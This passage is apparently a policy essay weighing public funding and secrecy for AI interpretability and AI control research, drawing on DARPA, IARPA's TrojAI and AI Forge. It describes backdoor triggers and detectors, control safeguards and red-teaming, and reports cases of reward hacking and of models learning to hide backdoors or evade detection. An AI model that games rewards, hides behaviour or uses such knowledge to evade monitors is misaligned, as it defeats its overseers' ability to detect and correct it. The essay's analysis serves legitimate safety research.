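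Some of DARPA's money reached research on model internals. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared single units in image-recognition networks with concepts people can name, and found the units "significantly more interpretable than expected". XAI helped pay for that work and for a later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). The later study also acknowledges the National Science Foundation (NSF), IBM's joint laboratory with MIT, and public funders in Spain and Hong Kong. Researchers had begun matching units to concepts by 2015, before XAI existed. So DARPA helped an existing line of research continue, much as we would expect from Myers's work on NIH grants.

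### A contest to find sabotaged models

IARPA's TrojAI program began in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, a self-driving car's vision system might recognize every stop sign correctly except those with a certain yellow sticker.

The standards agency NIST trained clean and sabotaged models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. NIST ran the software on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores publicly. Outsiders could also enter, although fewer did than IARPA had hoped.

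*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes the two methods the teams settled on. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. The other searches for a trigger by working backward from the bad behavior. For example, if adding one small patch to almost any picture makes the model answer "speed limit", the patch may be a trigger. The second method was slower, but it held up better as models grew.

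The contest scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. NIST's sabotaged models in that round all had strong backdoors, which worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. They had only 12 such models, so the exact scores are unreliable. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions, detectors scored almost as well on weaker backdoors as on strong ones.

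Reese and colleagues report that overfitting was a constant problem. Teams tuned their detectors to the models in each round, and a change in how NIST trained the models could make the detectors less accurate. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The organizers also found problems with their original metrics and changed them partway through. By the end, nobody could reliably remove a backdoor, and detecting them in large language models remained an unsolved problem.

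The evaluators themselves did some of the program's most careful interpretability work. They recorded a language model's internal activity on text that set off a backdoor and on text that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's internal activity, and new text can be scored by how far its activity points that way:

score = activity × (average with the backdoor active − average without)

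The multiplication here is a dot product, which multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The method, called a linear probe, worked well. But even a probe on the model's raw input did well at first, probably because it recognized the last word of the trigger. When the evaluators added that word to the clean text too, the input probe did no better than chance, while probes from about the fourth layer onward still worked. Without that check, the evaluators could have concluded that the backdoor was detectable before the model did any processing.

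The probe needs examples of the trigger, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody knows about. It would have been of little use on the leaderboard, but it gave researchers a better idea of where in a model the sabotage takes effect.

### Can people understand a single neuron?

Interpretability researchers still disagree about what to study. A neuron in a language model outputs a number that controls how strongly the model adds a fixed pattern to its later calculations. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, often a sparse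 autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he says researchers can now understand most neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks more than 99.99 percent of what goes on inside the top models remains unexplained.

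Cammarata had some support from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's calculations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. In one test, the company kept only the most active neurons in part of a model for each word, roughly 8 percent of them, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

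That test used only one model. Eighteen days later, a pseudonymous researcher published a similar test on 23 open models, with data anyone can download. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent from the smallest model to the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. A reader could cite the falling share to support Goodfire's view, or the rising number to dispute it.

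The two sides also have no agreed definition of what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that makes a model more likely to produce the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does two unrelated things if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program, use the second standard and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

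Outsiders can run these experiments only on open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret. Even open models can be too big for a university to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so just loading it requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

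### What public money could add

Interpretability is not short of money the way climate modeling was in the 1960s. Companies employ large teams, and foundations now spend far more on AI safety than governments do. But a company has little reason to pay someone to repeat a rival's experiment on 23 models, and a researcher who does so gets less credit than the one who made the original claim. A government could pay for replication as a public service.

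State money could also fund long projects, as the National Center for Atmospheric Research did by giving climate modelers their own budget line. An interpretability group with similar support could spend five years studying what a neuron does without having to show a customer anything. Climate modelers can still study the atmosphere they studied in 1964, but a language model may be obsolete within a year, so a long grant should support people and methods rather than a detailed map of one model. The grant should also outlast a mission agency's interest. When DARPA's Nile Blue climate program ended, its work continued only because civilian agencies took it over.

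Shared equipment has perhaps the best record. The submersible Alvin and the particle accelerators led to discoveries their military and nuclear sponsors had no particular need for. Interpretability's equivalents are open models, software and the computers to run them. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers run experiments inside large models remotely. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share interpretability tools, lists it as a collaborator, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. TrojAI also shares collections of sabotaged models, though none is as large as today's leading models.

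A government that wants outsiders to study the leading models needs the owners' consent or a new law, because it cannot buy a model the way the Navy bought ships. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has access agreements with the main developers, and it could bring in outside researchers to repeat a company's experiments on its models. Any foundation would find it hard to match that access if a government required it by law.

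Independence from the companies matters most when a company uses interpretability to argue that its own model is safe. In the AES encryption contest, rival teams could check each other's ciphers because cryptographers agreed on what counted as a break, but interpretability researchers can't yet agree whether the "John" neuron does one thing or two. Government involvement doesn't guarantee independence, since Anthropic is one of the backers of the AISI-led Alignment Project.

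### The pull of a usable product

An agency that has to approve AI systems will want a tool its auditors can use. The Navy wanted to know where sound would travel well rather than how the oceans worked, and XAI's tests of users had a similar effect on research into explanations. An interpretability program run for auditors could easily produce reports they find clear and reassuring, whether or not the reports are true.

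Private money has the same pull. Goodfire's research list includes a system that detects personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten and a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Yet Goodfire also published the papers that reopened the argument about neurons, so paying customers don't necessarily crowd out basic research. Practical work isn't always a distraction either, because it can be a fair test of whether understanding neurons is useful yet. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

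Fixing a metric too early is a more serious danger. If a government had started a five-year contest in 2024 to build the best sparse autoencoder, teams would now be competing to improve a tool that may be unnecessary. A team that suspected this would have had to give up its place on the leaderboard to find out. In TrojAI, the closest precedent, teams spent much of their effort tuning detectors to each round. Still, the organizers changed their metrics when they saw problems, and their own tests on weaker backdoors exposed the detectors' limits. Without a shared test, each team could have chosen models that made its method look good.

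TrojAI also had an advantage that an interpretability contest might lack, because NIST planted the backdoors and so knew the right answers. Nobody has such answers for a model that picked up a bad aim by accident during training. Researchers can train a model to have a bad aim and then see who finds it, but a method that finds planted aims may miss ones that arise by accident.

The evidence that state money makes researchers neglect basic questions is weaker. Oreskes found that oceanographers neglected marine life under the Navy, which dominated their field. DARPA never dominated interpretability, and it helped pay for early studies of single units, although most of its XAI program pursued something else. Most of the later move from studying neurons to using sparse autoencoders happened at companies and among independent researchers, so if it was a mistake, the state did not cause it. But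 a government program could make it harder to correct by writing the popular method into contracts and safety standards.

### Should findings about model internals be secret?

DARPA's XAI program shows that even a military agency can fund this research openly. DARPA barred classified data from the program and expected to put no limits on publishing fundamental research. Contractors doing other kinds of work needed DARPA's written permission to publish, and the agency told them to allow four weeks to get it.

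People who favor more secrecy worry that understanding a model also helps developers improve it. In a small example from XAI, a Berkeley team used a technique built for explanation to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of the image, and raised its accuracy on aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed a new kind of language model, H3, partly by testing it on simple memory tasks, one of which came from Anthropic's interpretability research. In February 2026 Goodfire published a way to use a model's internal features as rewards in training, so that it makes up fewer facts. That would make the model safer for a patient asking about drug doses, and also more valuable to the company selling it.

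The second worry is that a published detector will stop working. A developer who trains a model until it passes the detector may teach the model to hide the behavior rather than drop it. Reese and colleagues describe research in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognize the backdoor's trigger more precisely. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. Developers can learn from that finding not to rely on those methods, but it might also help someone recover the knowledge.

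An example from cryptography gives some support for keeping interpretability findings secret. IBM kept secret how it designed the DES cipher, which protected other ciphers from a specific attack. But most interpretability findings are much more general than that, and the companies best able to use them to build stronger models are often the ones that made the findings. Classifying Anthropic's discoveries would keep them from its rivals, but Anthropic could still use them. Secrecy would slow the leading company only if it also stopped that company from learning from others.

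The case for open publication is stronger in interpretability than in cryptography, because the findings are easier to get wrong. Anyone can check a recovered key, but a claim about what a neuron does may depend on the choice of text, the model or how the neuron's job is defined, and the researchers may not notice. Anthropic already publishes some results before they are finished, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat them like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. But the company chooses what to share, and it withheld a good deal from the public version of METR's assessment.

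If replication required a security clearance, the test on 23 models would probably not exist. Its author used a pseudonym, which no clearance process would allow, and published within three weeks of the paper being tested. The test might not have appeared until the new year under the 60-day review that the NSF once required of Leonard Adleman. Foreign researchers would be excluded. Gross's findings on wartime patents suggest that other people would also build less on the hidden results, though most patents describe inventions that work, while an interpretability paper may describe something that isn't in the model. Cleared researchers could check one another's work, but they would be few and would often share an employer or funder.

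TrojAI used secrecy more narrowly. NIST hid the models it used for scoring so that teams couldn't tune their detectors to them. Researchers still published their methods and could download other models to practice on. A government could do the same with a test for hidden aims. It could also delay publication of details that would let someone defeat a detector in use, with a fixed time limit and a right to appeal, as the NSA's voluntary review did for cryptography papers. A detector that works only while its method is secret would be a poor basis for approving a model, since the method will eventually leak.

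### Which kind of program would help

Public money would probably help interpretability more than harm it if it paid for access to leading models, computing, replication and long grants on questions no customer is asking. The field lacks these most, and companies have the least reason to provide them to outsiders. The case for a DARPA program with milestones and a leaderboard is weaker. Such a program could produce better detectors for known kinds of sabotage, which would be worth having, but the argument about neurons suggests the field is not ready to choose one measure of understanding and pay everyone to improve it.

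A contest would do less damage if it were a small part of the budget and its organizers regularly tested the winning entries on models unlike those in the contest. They could also pay a separate group to look for explanations that score well but are false. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, which is a reason to keep funding rival approaches.

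Broad secrecy would probably do more harm than good, even with generous funding. Evidence that published interpretability findings had substantially sped up the development of leading models could change this judgment. The known speedups are small, but companies have little reason to reveal large ones.

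## Would state money and secrecy help or distort AI control research?

AI Forge, the program that the White House asked DARPA to lead, opened in June 2026. It pays university teams to work on interpretability, resistance to attack, and control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad. Security agencies have more immediate uses for control than for most alignment research. They may also want to keep more of it secret, because publishing a safeguard's weakness could help a person or an AI system defeat it.

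### A problem security agencies know

Control researchers ask whether a safeguard would still work if the model were trying to subvert it, according to *ControlConf 2026*, a conference summary. Security officials ask much the same about their own staff. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) compares a misaligned AI to an insider threat, someone who uses legitimate access to steal or sabotage. Agencies already have offices and budgets for catching such people, so an official who wants to fund control research doesn't have to explain a new idea to her superiors. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 government sponsors for the program, 11 of them military or intelligence bodies.

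Control research also produces measurable results. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that control is far easier to evaluate than alignment, because testers only have to find out what a model can do, not what its goals are. An agency can hire a red team to test a system by attacking it, and count how often the safeguards stop the attacks.

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The agency can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, and it can ask for a lower figure next year. But an attacker with a 1 percent success rate would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an AI system more skilled than the red team might succeed more often.

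DARPA defines control more broadly than most researchers do. Its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), describes control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. The guide sets five control problems. One is getting models to recognize when they are unsure and ask a person for guidance. The other four are tracing where a system's parts came from, confining AI agents, correcting them while they run, and predicting how they will perform in the field. Some of this work serves needs that few other funders have, such as keeping an agent from leaking secrets between networks at different classification levels.

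For its list, DARPA drew heavily on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA mentions no university researchers in its account of the workshop, although they will do the work. It plans to revise the list every six months, so researchers may be able to influence later versions. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes three control problems, one of which is still about whether people can steer a system when its objectives change.

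### Buying time

An agency with a safeguard that scores well may see little reason to fund work on making the AI itself trustworthy. That would be a mistake if the safeguard stopped working on stronger models. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it warned that current methods for controlling AI would probably be insufficient for future systems.

Supporters of control reply that it gives researchers time for the harder work of learning to build trustworthy systems. Redwood Research points out that developers could use control to reduce the risk from scheming models right now. But the extra time only helps if enough people use it. Suppose the harder work takes 300 researcher-years and 60 people are working on it. They need five years, so they finish in time if control holds for six. If new control grants draw away 20 of them, the other 40 need seven and a half years, and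 control fails first. If the grants recruit from computer security instead, the 60 still finish in time. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, but the example shows why it matters where new control researchers come from.

So far there is little sign that control research is taking over. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is one of seven advisers to UK AISI's Alignment Project, yet the project's list of topics leaned toward theory. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which favors mathematical theory, is more than twice what it has promised Redwood.

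The American program, AI Forge, needs closer watching. Its projects last 12 months, with first-round budgets capped at $1.5 million, so applicants have a reason to propose tools they can demonstrate within a year. The NSF is also one of the program's sponsors. In 1980, Leonard Adleman could refuse the NSA's money because the NSF offered a civilian alternative. Alignment researchers who don't want to work for the military will have the same choice only if the NSF keeps funding the field outside AI Forge.

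### Who reads about a weakness?

People who find a software flaw often tell the company first, wait for a fix, and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns AI researchers against assuming that the lessons of this practice apply to them. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but in other fields the balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defense is possible and whether outsiders would have made the same discovery independently. A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas a weakness in an AI safeguard may come from how models learn, and there may be no known fix.

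Control researchers also have to consider that AI companies train their models on public text, including papers about how to supervise models. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* compares this to training a model on its test questions. The model then scores higher than it should, and people trust it too much. A model with harmful aims might also use what it has read to avoid detection.

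How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues for withholding descriptions of new ways that AI systems might misbehave, but also gives reasons for doubt. It cites experiments by Hu and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Text in a model's training data could affect how often it did this, but later training could counteract the effect. Documents asserting that Claude never cheats even made Claude cheat less. If these results apply more widely, publication could be fairly safe as long as developers know what to train against, and secrecy could keep them from knowing.

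*Don't talk about the AGI control problem* considers a philosophical argument for secrecy, that a misaligned AI could use open work on control to counter that work. The paper finds the usual objections unsuccessful but the case for a policy of silence inconclusive. It adds that the same worry probably applies to alignment research in general, though less directly. A government that accepted the argument might therefore find it hard to limit secrecy to control research.

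### Does a safeguard have a key?

Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about their system except the key. Designers of AI safeguards should also assume that an enemy knows how the safeguard works, because a capable AI system might figure that out without reading about it. A red team should therefore know everything about the safeguard it attacks. But an agency can give its red team the full design without giving it to everyone else, so good design doesn't require publication.

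Some safeguards lose little when people know about them. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if it knows about the restriction. Other safeguards depend on keeping a particular detail secret, much as a lock depends on its key. A tax office can announce that it audits returns at random without weakening the audits, as long as nobody knows which returns it will pick. A safeguard that depends on recognizing suspicious behavior could become less reliable once people know how it works, and its owner can't replace it as quickly as a stolen key.

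The open-design principle therefore applies only partly to control. It is a good reason to distrust a safeguard that works only in secret, but it doesn't follow that publishing every weakness is safe.

### Three ways to share the work

| Arrangement | Who can check the work | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | anyone with the skill and access to a suitable model | nobody by rule, but many people can't get that access |
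| Delayed or partial release | the developer and chosen reviewers first, others once they have the details | researchers the authors don't know or trust |
| Sharing among cleared researchers | people with clearance and permission to see the work | most foreigners, most academics and the public |

AI Forge is closest to full publication. GovSignals tells teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses and requires it to be fundamental research, the kind that scientists normally publish. DARPA says in its general grant guidance that it does not expect to limit publication of such research. But the government alone decides what counts as fundamental, and it can attach restrictions to everything else.

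Researchers can delay release until a countermeasure is ready, or they can publish their findings but hold back code or data that someone could easily misuse. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes both as possible compromises. A University of Washington team tried a version of this with Grover, a model it built to generate fake news so that people could study the threat. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, researchers could at first get the larger versions by emailing the team, which released them to everyone several months later. Requests by email work well for researchers the team recognizes, but less well for an unknown student abroad.

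Delaying publication can protect a system already in use while its developer repairs it. It offers much less protection against future models, which can access the paper whenever it comes out. Only withholding the details permanently would keep them from those models, and then most outsiders could never repeat the work. In the H5N1 bird flu dispute, officials found no practical way to send the missing details to everyone who needed them. Sharing such details should be easier for AI safeguards, because only a few companies build the leading models.

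Classification is the least flexible arrangement. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* notes that in the United States only government officials with the proper training and legal authority can decide to release classified information. If a cleared researcher found that a widely used safeguard fails, she could not warn a hospital that relied on it. Still, some work needs clearance, such as testing an AI agent on a military network or checking whether a safeguard protects real weapons information.

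The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models suggest who gets access when a government limits it to a trusted group. Two weeks after the original order, the department exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for one of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would leave out most AI safety researchers.

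The order also counted use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies since at least 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. If the department applied the order's interpretation again, an American company could need a license before letting a researcher in Toronto test its model's safeguards.

### Clearance and nationality

Nobody seems to have counted control researchers by nationality. The best available figures cover AI safety research, very broadly defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023.

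| Authors' organizations | Share of all AI safety articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| American | 30% | 44% |
| European | 18% | 17% |
| Chinese | 12% | 18% |

An article with authors from several regions counts in each. The figures leave out articles published only in Chinese, and some articles lack information about where their authors work. The figures also show where researchers work, not their citizenship, and many at American organizations are foreign. According to Lawfare, non-US citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports on two studies that found researchers born and educated in China in major roles at leading American AI laboratories. A rule that allowed only American citizens would exclude most researchers abroad and many in the United States.

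AI Forge is less restrictive. Foreign researchers can join a project, even as technical leads, but only citizens and permanent residents can be its principal investigators. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and get approval before the team can pitch its project. DARPA's general guidance for grants, by contrast, calls for checking for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and states that national origin has no bearing on the assessment.

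Reviewing researchers' foreign ties instead of their citizenship still requires people to do it well. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that the Pentagon is turning to AI for this work. Experts warned that the AI's errors about research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment.

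Britain's AI Security Institute is more open. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and only some roles require vetting. Vetting generally requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The chemical and biological team needs the highest clearance, and its notice, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, asks for five years' residence out of the past ten. A Brazilian engineer who moved to London last month could therefore start on much of the institute's work, but not on the chemical and biological work, which is the closest to weapons.

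Strict rules could also drive people away. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies for China. This is only a prediction, but such a move is easier to imagine now that Chinese companies and universities offer leading AI research that was hard to find there five or ten years earlier (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

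Some researchers would object to the funder as well as the rules. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at top AI conferences. They had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, but a strong majority wanted research institutions to review work before publication. Unless their views have changed since then, they would probably accept limits on publishing a dangerous paper more readily from their own university than from the Pentagon.

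### What to fund and what to hold back

State money would probably help control research more than harm it. Security agencies have experience with hostile insiders and can offer realistic places to test safeguards, which foundations mostly cannot. A public contest also suits control better than interpretability, because people can agree that a red team has broken a safeguard if it causes the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. Organizers could copy much of the AES encryption contest, as long as they had a plan for any break that nobody could yet repair.

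The main danger of state money is that agencies will come to treat containment as a permanent substitute for trustworthy systems. They could reduce this danger by reserving part of the budget, before any contest begins, for research on what goals models have and why. A civilian agency would be best placed to manage those funds, since it has no network of its own to protect and less need for a result within a year.

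Broad secrecy would distort the field because it would exclude many of the people most likely to notice that a safeguard doesn't work. Governments have a better case for hiding a few specific things, such as test questions, the settings that protect a working system, and anything that reveals how to build a weapon. For other serious weaknesses, researchers could tell the affected developers first and publish by a fixed date. If a developer still had no fix by then, the researchers could announce that the safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it, so that users would know not to rely on it.
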